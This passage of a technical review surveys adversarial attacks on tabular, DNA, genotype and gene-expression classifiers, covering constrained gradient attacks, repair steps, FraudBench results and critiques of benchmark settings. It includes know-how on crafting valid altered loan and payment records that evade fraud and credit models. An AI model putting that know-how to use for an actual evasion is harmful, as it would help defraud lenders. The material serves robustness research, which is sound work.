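The sign step leaves the instalment about $50 too low. A repair step then recomputes it from the other fields. This makes the record valid but raises the instalment above its original value, so the loss ends lower than it started. The instalment has also moved by 0.102 standard deviations, slightly outside the budget, because the repair came after the projection.

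The attack went wrong because it treated the instalment as a feature it could change independently. Raising the amount by one standard deviation raises the instalment by 1.11, so the amount's effective slope is 0.1 − 0.5 × 1.11, or about −0.46. Lowering the amount by 0.08 standard deviations and the rate by 0.1 would have raised the loss by about 0.06 while keeping every field consistent and within the budget. ConAML, an attack on industrial control data described in the 2025 review, works roughly this way, computing gradients through the independent features and adjusting the dependent ones to match. The better-known general attacks on tabular data use penalties and repair steps instead.

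### CPGD and penalties for broken rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, introduced constrained PGD, or CPGD. It converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the size of the violation:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
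| a equals b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several permitted values | the distance to the nearest permitted value |
| two rules must both hold | the sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two rules must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

CPGD then runs PGD on the loss minus the sum of the penalties. It uses a repair function for rules whose penalties are unsuitable for gradient steps.

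The form from the earlier example lists a mortgage of 20,000 euros, card debt of 5,000 and total debt of 25,000. If the model uses only the total and each sign step moves a field by 1,000 euros, the first step lowers the total to 24,000, so the two parts no longer add up to it. The penalty then pushes both parts down. It also pushes the total up, but too weakly to stop it from falling. After the second step, the mortgage is 19,000, the card debt 4,000 and the total 23,000, so the form adds up again.

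This works only if the second step is as long as the first. If each step is a tenth as long as the one before, the second closes only 100 euros of the 1,000-euro gap, and all the steps after the first close about 111 euros in total, so the amounts on the form never add up.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues compared CPGD with plain PGD, with PGD followed by a mathematical solver that looks for a nearby valid record, and with the evolutionary search MOEVA. They used neural networks trained on LCLD, a version of the Lending Club data with ten rules between features, and on CTU, a table of network traffic with 360 such rules. The figures are percentages of the attacked records:

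| Attack | LCLD: valid | LCLD: prediction changed | LCLD: both | CTU: valid | CTU: prediction changed | CTU: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| PGD, then solver | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CPGD | 61.7 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 17.6 | 0 |
| MOEVA | 100 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On CTU, plain PGD changed every prediction but produced no valid records. The solver then made every record valid, but this also returned every prediction to its original value. Rounding at the end of an attack can similarly undo a change of category.

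A record that misses a rule by a fraction of a cent may still pass in practice, since lenders round instalments. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) therefore measures the size of violations by summing their squares over six LCLD rules. Its attack fooled the network as well as CPGD and CAPGD did and came much closer to satisfying the rules. Smaller violations help an attacker only if they are within the tolerance of the lender's checks.

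### How far CPGD can move

CPGD's step size starts at 0.1ε and is divided by 10 at regular intervals. Each interval is a seventh of the total number of iterations, rounded down. With 10 iterations, each interval is one iteration, so the steps are 0.1ε, 0.01ε, 0.001ε and so on. If every update has unit length before scaling, these steps add up to about 0.11ε. With 100 iterations, each interval is 14 iterations and the steps add up to 1.56ε.

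Simonetto and colleagues ran CPGD for 10 iterations when they introduced CAPGD in 2024. CAPGD makes four changes:

- It adopts Auto-PGD's adaptive step size, starting at 2ε.
- It adds momentum.
- It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
- After each iteration, it recomputes every feature that a rule defines in terms of others.

Under an L2 budget of 0.5, CAPGD lowered accuracy far more than CPGD did. On URL, the table of web addresses, TabTransformer's robust accuracy was 91.9% against CPGD and 10.9% against CAPGD. On LCLD, CPGD left the accuracy of the neural network RLN unchanged at 68.3%, while CAPGD cut it to 0.2%.

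If its updates had unit length, CPGD could use only about a ninth of its budget in this comparison. The formulas don't establish whether they did, because the 2021 paper gives a sign step and the 2024 paper gives a raw gradient, whose length varies from record to record. A sign step on URL's 63 features is √63 times as long as a unit step, which would raise the total distance CPGD could move to 0.88ε, still less than the full budget.

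The 2021 experiment did not have this problem because it used 1,000 iterations, which gives a total travel of nearly 16ε under the same schedule. CPGD still succeeded on only 9.85% of the loans, and doubling the iterations raised the success rate to 10.75%. CPGD's weakness on LCLD therefore has at least one other cause.

### What made CAPGD stronger

Simonetto and colleagues also removed CAPGD's components one at a time. Averaged over five neural networks, robust accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

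| Attack | URL | LCLD | WIDS (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.4 | 67.7 | 76.5 |
| CPGD | 91.4 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| CAPGD without adaptive steps | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 |
| CAPGD without repair at each iteration | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 |
| CAPGD without the start from the original | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 |
| CAPGD without the random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 |
| Full CAPGD | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 |

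Repair made no difference on URL or WIDS, whose rules are all linear or simple if-then statements. It mattered most on LCLD, which has non-linear rules such as the instalment formula. TabNet's robust accuracy there was 6.3% with repair at each iteration and 30.4% without it.

Removing any one of the tested components left most of CAPGD's advantage over CPGD intact on URL and LCLD. All the variants kept momentum and probably still took much longer steps than CPGD. The longer steps are the more likely explanation because CPGD could move so little. On WIDS, adaptive steps account for more than half of the improvement.

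Another comparison supports the idea that CPGD's settings were at fault. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, found CPGD stronger than CAPGD on URL and WIDS. Against TabTransformer on URL, CPGD succeeded on 85% of records and CAPGD on 59%. A longer run would explain the reversal. The budgets may also have differed, because the paper gives its L2 limit as 0.5 in one place and 0.05 in another.

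Longer steps can also weaken an attack. When Simonetto and colleagues raised ε from 1 to 5 on LCLD, the network STG's robust accuracy under CAA, which runs CAPGD and then MOEVA, rose from 38.5% to 48.9%. The larger budget includes every record that the smaller one allows, so the attack must have missed adversarial examples that it found at ε = 1. Ten iterations that begin with a step of 2ε probably search such a large region too coarsely.

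None of the results at ε = 0.5 involve a valid change of category. These models use one-hot encoding, so switching from one category to another changes the input by about 1.41 in L2 distance, which exceeds the budget. CAPGD's success on LCLD therefore comes from the numeric columns.

### When hundreds of rules interlock

On CTU, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, and neither did CPGD or LowProFool. MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero under the same budget.

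MOEVA starts from copies of the original record, which already satisfy every rule, and scores the altered records on three objectives: a low probability for the true class, a small distance from the original, and a low total penalty. It uses the same penalties as CPGD but does not require their gradients.

The budget was not the main obstacle to attacking the other networks either. Raising ε from 0.5 to 5 lowered TabTransformer's robust accuracy under CAA from 95.3% to 86.5% and left RLN's at 94.0%. A longer search was far more effective against RLN, whose robust accuracy fell to 24.1% with 200 generations instead of 100, and to zero with 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood even the longest search almost completely, so they may be robust at this budget, or the search may still have been too weak.

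Simonetto and colleagues attributed CPGD's failure on CTU to its 360 penalties, whose gradients can point in different or opposite directions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing some of the rules. CAPGD's repair step may not help much either. It recomputes features that an equation defines, but it cannot compute a feature's value from a limit such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

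CTU is weaker evidence against gradient attacks in general. Of its 360 rules, 326 are linear, and finding the nearest record that satisfies a set of linear rules is a standard optimisation problem. An attack could solve it after every step, but the 2021 study ran its solver only at the end. The features come from the work behind FENCE, a gradient attack that changes the feature with the steepest gradient together with the features that depend on it. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that this specialised method produces valid records, but they could not reuse it on other data.

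They also tried using the difficulty of satisfying rules as a defence. They added features that record whether exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average, and required the attacker to keep these values consistent. MOEVA's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% on LCLD and from 100% to zero on CTU. The protection may be weaker in practice, because a bank would compute such features itself from the submitted form. An attacker could do the same with a repair step, so the added rules would hold automatically.

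### How much adaptation is enough

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues count 13 adapted image methods among 19 gradient attacks, and infer that small changes to existing attacks might be enough in many situations. They add that categorical features and complicated dependencies often need specialised methods. The count mainly reflects what researchers chose to build, so it is poor evidence of what works.

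CAPGD's results are better evidence. On URL, LCLD and WIDS, it reduced robust accuracy more than MOEVA did in 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and network. It took at most 8 seconds, compared with 48 to 165 for MOEVA, although MOEVA might have outperformed CAPGD more often with a longer search. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) uses CAA, which combines the two attacks, as the standard attack in its benchmark of more than 200 models across five applications and seven defences.

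Silva and colleagues found that enforcing the rules added little to the running time of their black-box attacks, and Ben-Tov and colleagues report that their constrained attack runs about as fast as plain PGD.

The clearest counterexamples outside CTU are Heloc, a table of credit applications, and FSP, a table of faults in steel plates. In the 2024 tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the networks misclassified 24–37% of the unaltered records. CPGD and CAPGD raised these error rates by at most 11 percentage points, while MOEVA raised them to between 74% and 100%. Both tables have far fewer features than CTU, so the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. The study did not isolate the cause, and it is unclear whether different settings would have helped.

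A generative model also beat the gradient attacks on both tables. Dyrmishi and colleagues took four models that normally generate realistic synthetic records and modified them to alter real ones, with training that rewarded small changes and wrong predictions. They also added a layer that repairs any record that breaks the rules. Against RLN on Heloc, the best of the four, based on WGAN, succeeded on 31% of the records without repair and 93% with repair after generation.

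This attack failed on WIDS, where its success rates were no higher than the models' ordinary error rates. The other three generative models were mostly ineffective. The 2025 review also concludes that most attacks based on generative networks are weaker than the best gradient and search methods.

### FraudBench: filtering or repairing

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, published in August 2026, measured how much depends on when an evaluator enforces the rules. They attacked a small neural network on four financial tables, using CAPGD with its rules switched off as the starting point. The L∞ budget was 0.1 on standardised features and each attack ran for ten iterations. They compared four procedures:

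- The attack ignores all rules.
- The attack ignores all rules, and a filter discards the invalid records afterwards.
- A repair step enforces selected rules after every iteration.
- The attack repairs the record and also applies a mutability mask, which freezes fields such as credit-bureau data.

They counted the valid records whose prediction changed. They also reported PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks frauds or defaults above other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1. These are averages over three runs:

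| Table | Measure | No rules | Filter afterwards | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (loans) | Valid changed predictions | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| LCLD (loans) | PR-AUC (0.308 unaltered) | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | Valid changed predictions | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | PR-AUC (0.433 unaltered) | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
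| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | Valid changed predictions | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | PR-AUC (0.626 unaltered) | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| CCFD (card payments) | Valid changed predictions | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| CCFD (card payments) | PR-AUC (0.683 unaltered) | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

CCFD's features are anonymised combinations of the original ones, so there are no meaningful rules to enforce and the filter changes nothing.

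On LCLD, the network looks almost perfectly safe under the filter, with only 3.7 valid changed predictions. Recomputing the instalment after each iteration raises that number to 2,071. Adding the mask raises it to about 2,830, even though the attacker controls fewer fields. Both procedures changed about 2,830 predictions in total, but 73.2% of them were valid with recomputation alone and 100% with the mask. The mask probably helped by freezing fields whose changes had broken other rules, such as the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts.

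On IEEE-CIS, the mask has the opposite effect. The network appears to rely heavily on fields that a fraudster cannot change, so freezing them cuts valid changed predictions from 93.7 to 4.3 and restores most of the PR-AUC.

The repair step on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov sets the highest column in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. With ε = 0.1, the highest column is always the original category, so repair undoes any change to the categories. FraudBench therefore does not measure how vulnerable these models are to a fraudster who picks a different valid category. Restoring the categories explains much of the change on Sparkov, where repair raises PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, so most of the damage in the unrestricted attack must have come from impossible mixtures of categories.

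The filtered PR-AUC scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov exactly match the scores on unaltered data, which suggests that the benchmark restores the original record when it rejects an altered one. In the same benchmark, the neural network is the most robust of three models on IEEE-CIS under Square Attack and XGBoost is the least, but filtering reverses the order. The neural network's filtered score is 0.432, almost the same as its score on unaltered data, so the filtered ranking probably reflects how well the models perform without an attack.

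Zeng and colleagues also tested defences against the attack with repair and mask. Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on LCLD from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean left PR-AUC at 0.105, as expected, since the attack moves most values by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended one did on unaltered loans, which is a reason to also test it with another attack, such as MOEVA.

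### Learning the rules from data

All these tests require someone to write down the rules. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, automates this step. It searches the training data for combinations of values that almost never occur together, and makes a rule against each. It allows up to 1% of the data to violate a rule, so that a few faulty entries do not cause it to miss a real rule.

Strict and loose sets of rules fail in opposite ways. On the bank table, the researchers checked how many genuine customers satisfied all the mined rules, and how often the rules caught records that they had deliberately made invalid:

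| Set of mined rules | Genuine records accepted | Invalid records caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from an older method | 99.1% | 7.9% |

They chose the set of 5,000, which rejects about one genuine customer in eight, partly because mining cannot distinguish rules from strong tendencies.

CaFA's attack, TabPGD, scales each step to the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it sums the gradients over all iterations and picks the category with the largest total. An optional extension runs the attack repeatedly, freezing the least useful feature each time, to change as few features as possible. A solver then adjusts the record to satisfy the mined rules, again changing as few features as it can.

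On a table of phishing websites with rules from the older method, 77.7% of TabPGD's records were valid and misclassified before the solver ran, compared with 3.3% for a tuned version of plain PGD. After the solver ran, the figures were 87.6% and 67.1%. The solver helped plain PGD here, although it had not on LCLD or CTU in 2021. Looser rules may be the reason, since a solver can satisfy them without undoing much of the attack.

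CaFA is now a ready-made test for tabular data. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used Auto-PGD on images but CaFA on three tabular datasets, because CaFA keeps the records valid.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether real web pages could match their altered records. They attacked the features of 11 phishing websites, then tried to edit the pages to match. The best version of the attack evaded the detector on about 55% of the sites. Adding the mined rules brought no improvement over changing as few features as possible. The rules captured obvious facts, such as that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler links between the proportions of different kinds of hyperlink. The solver sometimes broke these links when it adjusted a record to fit the mined rules. Eleven sites are too few to rank the versions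 precisely, but they show that a record can satisfy every listed rule and still describe a page that nobody could build.

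## DNA sequences and genotypes

The only formal rule for a DNA sequence is that every position holds A, C, G or T. There are no totals or instalments to recompute, so replacing one letter with another always gives a valid sequence. The difficulty is that a letter cannot change slightly. Replacing C with A turns the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), and replacing C with G or T is an equally large change in every norm.

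An L∞ budget can't limit how many bases an attack changes in a one-hot encoded DNA sequence. Any number of substitutions, whether 1 or 200, has an L∞ size of 1, so an ε below 1 allows no substitutions and an ε of 1 allows every sequence of the same length. The L2 size does grow with the number of edits, since k substitutions have a size of √(2k), but it is simpler to state the number of substitutions.

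The number of substitutions allowed also determines the size of the search. A 300-letter sequence has only 900 possible single substitutions, so an evaluator can try them all. It has about 404,000 possible pairs of substitutions and about 120 million sets of three, and a gradient is more useful for searching these.

Insertions and deletions need to be measured by edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Inserting one letter at the start moves every later letter along by one place, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences throughout the sequence, but the edit distance is 1.

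Some papers use ε differently. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models* (Yoo, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the share of the sequence that an attack alters. An ε of 0.1 there means altering about 30 letters in a 300-letter sequence, whereas FGSM with ε = 0.1 on one-hot columns changes no letters.

### The arbitrary part of the gradient

In real one-hot DNA, the four columns at each position always sum to 1. The training data therefore contains examples where one column falls as another rises, but none where all four rise together. The network can respond arbitrarily to all four rising without losing accuracy, even on test data, because the columns sum to 1 there too. The gradient includes this arbitrary response along with the useful information. Other one-hot features, such as housing status, have the same problem.

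Suppose a position holds C, and the useful slopes of the loss for A, C, G and T are (0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.1). If the arbitrary part adds 0.5 to each, the gradient is (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4). All four slopes are positive, so FGSM with ε = 0.3 changes (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0.3). The entry for C still exceeds the others by 1, as it would at any ε. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.60, but all of that rise comes from increasing the four entries equally, which no change to a real sequence can do.

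Majdandzic and colleagues remove the arbitrary part by subtracting the mean of the four slopes. Here the mean is 0.5, which leaves (0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.1), so a sign step now raises A and lowers C and T. The uncorrected gradient ranked the letters in the same order, but the sign step discarded that ranking because it uses only the signs. The rounding threshold remains, so A still replaces C only if ε exceeds 0.5.

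Even after the correction, a sign step does not keep the sum of the columns at 1. With ε = 0.3, it produces (0.3, 0.7, 0, −0.3), which sums to 0.7. PGD would then compute its next gradient at a point unlike anything in the training data. An L2 step keeps the sum at 1 because it is proportional to the corrected slopes, which sum to zero. Individual columns can still become negative.

Attacks that compare whole substitutions don't need the correction. The estimated effect of replacing C with A is the difference between two slopes, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the offset cancels. Running the model on each substituted sequence (*in silico* mutagenesis) also avoids the problem because it uses only real sequences.

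Majdandzic and colleagues measured the arbitrary part as the angle between the gradient and the set of points whose columns add up to 1. In the example above, the angle is 76°. Geometrically, the slopes for the four letters at a position can all have the same sign only if the angle is above 30°, and they always do if it is above 60°. In convolutional networks trained to recognise regulatory DNA, about 5–15% of positions had angles above 60° and about 20–40% had angles above 30°. These figures are for the gradient of the prediction, but they also apply to the gradient of the loss in a two-class model, because the two gradients lie along the same line. An uncorrected sign step would therefore move all four letters in the same direction at no fewer than about 5–15% of positions and no more than about 20–40%.

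This explains only part of why sign steps fail on DNA. At most positions the slopes have mixed signs, and the letter stays the same because ε is too small. Many of the large angles also occur at positions that hardly affect the prediction. Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger random starting weights increased the arbitrary part, which suggests that much of it is left over from before training. They wanted to make explanations of predictions more reliable and did not test the correction in attacks.

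### Attacks on embeddings

Embeddings, the learned vectors that models look up for tokens, are continuous, so FGSM and PGD can perturb them without adaptation. However, the perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any real sequence.

Suppose a model has four tokens with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The current token is at (1, 0), where the gradient is (0.2, 0.5). FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the embedding to (1.1, 0.1), which is still closest to the original token, so converting it back to a sequence undoes the attack. The gradient can still help choose a substitution. Replacing the token with the one at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), which raises the loss by an estimated −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. The estimates for the other two tokens are negative, so only the token at (0, 1) is worth trying.

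Replacing tokens one at a time can also fail to give a real sequence. If the overlapping tokens are ACG and CGT, replacing only the second with CTT leaves the sequence's third letter as G in the first token and T in the second. With byte-pair encoding, new letters can change how the tokenizer splits the sequence, so the token the attack chose may not appear when the edited sequence is tokenized. An evaluator should therefore convert the result to letters, tokenize it again and measure the attack's success on the new tokens.

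An attack on embeddings measures how sensitive a model is to internal changes. Someone who can only submit a sequence cannot make those changes, so the result doesn't directly show whether they could fool the model.

In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) ran FGSM on the embeddings of ESM models, which process proteins as sequences of amino acids. They had adapted the models to classify mutations as harmless or disease-causing in two groups of inherited heart conditions. They scored each mutation by the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the normal and mutated proteins. With ε = 0.01, the AUC for arrhythmia fell from 0.80 to 0.78. For cardiomyopathy, the paper reports a fall from 0.80 to 0.62 in one place and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

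In a model with 1,280 numbers per amino acid, such as ESM-1b, a sign step with an ε of 0.01 moves each embedding by an L2 distance of about 0.36, which may be large or small depending on how far apart the embeddings of different amino acids are. Zhan and Moore describe the perturbed inputs as near-identical sequences, but they did not convert them back into amino acids, and the nearest real protein may be the original one. They also did not compare FGSM with random noise of the same size, so the small fall for arrhythmia may not be due to the gradient.

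Their other attack places ten trainable embeddings, called a soft prompt, in front of every protein. In the targeted version, training adjusts the prompt so that harmless mutations look disease-causing. Zhan (2025), in *Biosecurity-Aware AI*, reports the AUC for four models:

| Model | Cardiomyopathy, before | Cardiomyopathy, after | Arrhythmia, before | Arrhythmia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 150 million parameters | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
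| ESM2, 650 million parameters | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| ESM-1b | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ESM-1v | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The amino acids stay the same, but the ten extra embeddings do not represent amino acids, so a user could not add them by submitting a protein. Both papers are also inconsistent about whether the attack updates the whole model along with the prompt or only the prompt. If the model's weights changed, the experiment partly shows that further training can make a model worse, which is different from finding an input that causes it to make errors.

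### PGD and substitution attacks in GenoArmory

GenoArmory, by Luo and colleagues, compares PGD with the substitution attacks BertAttack, TextFooler and FIMBA on five DNA models and 26 classification datasets. The sequences are 70 to 1,000 letters long, and the tasks include recognising promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. BertAttack and TextFooler were developed for text and replace the tokens that matter most to the prediction. BertAttack uses a language model to propose replacements. FIMBA was designed for genomic data and changes the most influential features without using gradients.

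These are the average success rates over the datasets, which Luo and colleagues calculate as the relative drop in accuracy, in per cent:

| Attack | DNABERT-2 | Nucleotide Transformer | Nucleotide Transformer 2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 96.2 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| TextFooler | 92.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 38.3 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 47.9 | 39.1 |
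| FIMBA | 39.9 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

The paper's comparison does not establish that PGD is weaker than the two text attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, although PGD looks much weaker in the results. The paper gives no ε, step size or number of steps for PGD, and the software reads the attack's settings from a separate file. If the steps combined were too short to use the budget, PGD would look weak on any kind of data. The paper also doesn't report how many letters BertAttack and TextFooler changed. An attack that can rewrite much of a sequence should succeed more often than one confined to a small region around the original.

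PGD's success rate against HyenaDNA is above 90% on 12 of the 26 datasets and at most about 25% on the other 14, a split that the average obscures. The split doesn't follow the type of task. In two of the datasets, the task is to predict different chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, and PGD's success rate is 91.1% on one and 4.5% on the other. A gradient attack can therefore be very effective against this model, but something that varies between datasets, such as the fine-tuned weights or the scale of the gradients, prevents it from working well on the others. Luo and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

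On DNABERT-2, by contrast, PGD's success rate is mostly between 32% and 46%. If a two-class model starts with an accuracy of 85%, a relative drop of 38% leaves 53%, which is close to chance when the classes are equally common. An effective attack should push accuracy towards zero, because it makes the model choose the wrong class. A result near 50% could mean that PGD disrupted the embeddings so much that the model gave the same answer to every sequence. That is a different problem from steps that are too small, and the averages alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

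It is also unclear whether PGD's results correspond to real sequences. GenoAdv, the collection of adversarial examples that Luo and colleagues built for training, includes examples from the other three attacks but not from PGD. Leaving PGD out would make sense if it produced only altered embeddings, but the researchers list PGD examples among the benchmark's other published material.

In tests of defences, resistance to PGD was a poor guide to resistance to substitutions. With FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings during training, HyenaDNA kept 87.0% of its accuracy under PGD, up from 52.1% without it. Under TextFooler the share rose from 11.6% to 69.6%, but under BertAttack only from 0.3% to 1.1%. For Nucleotide Transformer 2, FreeLB raised the share from 65.6% to 88.5% under PGD, from 3.4% to 18.2% under TextFooler and from 0.4% to 0.7% under BertAttack. A developer who tested these defended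 models only with PGD would greatly overestimate their robustness.

Luo and colleagues also suggest that byte-pair encoding makes models more robust than fixed k-mers do, because an edit leaves some tokens unchanged. The evidence is slight. Averaged over the four attacks, success rates range only from 66.6% to 69.2% across the five models, and HyenaDNA, which uses single-nucleotide tokens, has the lowest rate.

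A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of substitutions and include an attack that uses the gradient to choose its substitutions. GenoArmory shows that PGD, as Luo and colleagues configured it, lowered accuracy less than the text attacks did, but not that gradients are uninformative for DNA models.

### Edits that change the biology

An adversarial example must keep its true class, but a DNA edit can change the class, because a single substitution can stop a gene or a promoter from working. The models that Zhan and Moore attacked are meant to detect such effects, so a model whose output never changed after one substitution would be useless for the task.

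Luo and colleagues report that attacks often change biologically important regions, and take this as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. That may be true, but edits in those regions are also the most likely to change the correct answer. If an attack disables a promoter and the model no longer classifies the sequence as one, the benchmark counts an error even though the model may be right.

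In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) define synonymous adversarial examples, a concept meant to apply to any discrete data. Their algorithm consistently found such examples in both sentiment classification and DNA classification. They attribute these examples to spurious correlations between tokens and classes. For instance, a short run of letters might by chance be more common among the promoters in a training set. A model that relies on that run will change its prediction when the run disappears, even if the promoter still works.

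Yoo and colleagues tried to preserve meaning by changing larger units. They attacked DNABERT-2, the Nucleotide Transformer and GROVER, another DNA language model, on promoter detection and on sorting antibiotic-resistance genes into nine drug classes. Their attacks use trial and error instead of gradients:

- The nucleotide-level attack replaces single letters.
- The codon-level attack replaces codons, the groups of three letters that each specify an amino acid in a protein.
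- The back-translation attack converts the sequence to amino acids and then back to one of the DNA sequences that could encode them.

The nucleotide-level attack lowered accuracy most, and DNABERT-2 was the least robust of the three models. Yoo and colleagues then checked whether a database search still assigned the altered resistance genes to the same species as the originals. With 10% of each sequence altered, about 93% matched under both the nucleotide-level and the codon-level attack. At 30%, 16.3% matched under the nucleotide-level attack and 75.8% under the codon-level attack, and at 50% the matches fell to 0.5% and 13.0%. Accuracy at the larger budgets is therefore measured on sequences that no longer resemble the originals, and their original labels may be wrong. Yoo and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini for the same task, and its accuracy fell to 31.8% at the strongest setting,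 where this problem with the labels is most serious.

The codon-level attack does better on this check partly because two codons can share letters, so replacing 30% of the codons can alter fewer than 30% of the letters. Replacing whole codons is only sure to preserve a protein if each replacement codes for the same amino acid, and Yoo and colleagues do not describe such a restriction. The argument for replacing whole codons is also weak for promoters, most of which do not encode proteins and so have no codons.

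A species match is only a rough check of whether the label still holds, because one harmful substitution can disable a gene without affecting the match. For promoters, Yoo and colleagues compared the proportion of G and C before and after the attack. The correlation was still 0.90 when 50% of the letters were altered, but a sequence can keep its proportion of G and C and lose the other features that matter. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory tests of the altered sequences would be more convincing.

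The label is much more likely to stay correct when an edit changes only the recorded sequence and not the DNA itself. If a sequencing machine misreads a letter, the molecule is unchanged, so its correct label is too. When Yoo and colleagues simulated realistic sequencing errors, the Nucleotide Transformer's accuracy on promoters fell from 88.9% to 86.1%. Because the correct labels had not changed, the additional misclassifications were real mistakes by the model. The sequencing errors were random, however, so the drop is weak evidence about worst-case accuracy.

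### Gradient attacks on genotypes

Genotype data suit gradient attacks better than DNA sequences do. When a model's input is the number of copies of a variant at each position (0, 1 or 2), each position has one column instead of four, so the gradient lacks the arbitrary offset found in one-hot DNA. The gradient's sign indicates whether adding or removing a copy would raise the loss, although an attack must still change the count by whole copies.

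Models that infer ancestry combine weak evidence from many positions, much as an image classifier combines many pixels. Suppose a linear model reads 10,000 positions, and each extra copy shifts its score by 0.01 up or down. Moving every code by 0.03 in the useful direction would shift the score by 3, but fractional copies are impossible. The attack can get the same shift by changing 300 codes, or 3% of them, by one whole copy each. Fewer changes are enough if some positions have larger weights. Against a neural network, the attack would have to recompute the slopes after every few changes.

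Montserrat and Ioannidis (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Genotype Sequences*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2022, provide an early success. Zhan and Moore describe their method as a white-box attack that uses gradients, and Yoo and colleagues report that it substantially degraded models that infer ancestry from genotypes. (Luo and colleagues mistakenly credit the same paper with the codon-level and back-translation attacks.)

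The published code of Montserrat and Ioannidis tests two neural networks. LAI-Net assigns an ancestry to each stretch of a genome, and Neural ADMIXTURE estimates what share of a genome comes from each ancestral population. The code also creates altered genotypes meant to fool two simpler methods. Principal component analysis summarises thousands of positions in a few numbers, and k-nearest neighbours classifies a person by the most similar people in the data. Like a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours has no useful gradient, because its answer changes only when the set of neighbours does.

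Editing a genotype file does not change the person's ancestry, so a model that assigns the edited file to a different population is wrong, however many positions the attack changed. Ancestry prediction is therefore a cleaner test of gradient attacks than promoter detection, where the edit may change the correct label.

An attack that makes a model give a wrong answer can still be easy to detect. Neighbouring positions are correlated, so changing scattered positions can create combinations that hardly ever occur in real genomes, even though every code is valid. Montserrat and Ioannidis separately tested whether such manipulation can be detected, which matters to any laboratory that accepts genotype files from outside.

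## Gene expression profiles

Gene expression profiles are a better test than loan tables of why gradient attacks carry over poorly from images, because they share only some properties of images. Their values are numeric, and *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that analysts usually keep the 2,000 to 5,000 genes that vary most between cells, which gives a profile about as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 photograph. But genes have no natural order, many of them rise and fall together, and typically more than 90% of the entries in a single-cell table are zeros. A gradient attack should therefore work here if it needs only a smooth model and many numeric inputs, and fail if it needs spatial structure.

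In published experiments, FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD usually change the predictions of neural networks that take expression data as input. The weakness of these attacks is in the altered profiles they produce, especially for single cells.

### A sign step on a mostly silent cell

Suppose a network reads 2,500 genes from a cell in which 2,250 are silent and 250 are active. The values are logarithms of the counts plus one, so a silent gene has the value 0 and a gene with one molecule has 0.69. The slope for a silent gene is usually not zero, because the network would respond if the gene became active. A sign step therefore moves silent genes too. With ε = 0.1 and positive slopes for half of the genes, the cell changes as follows:

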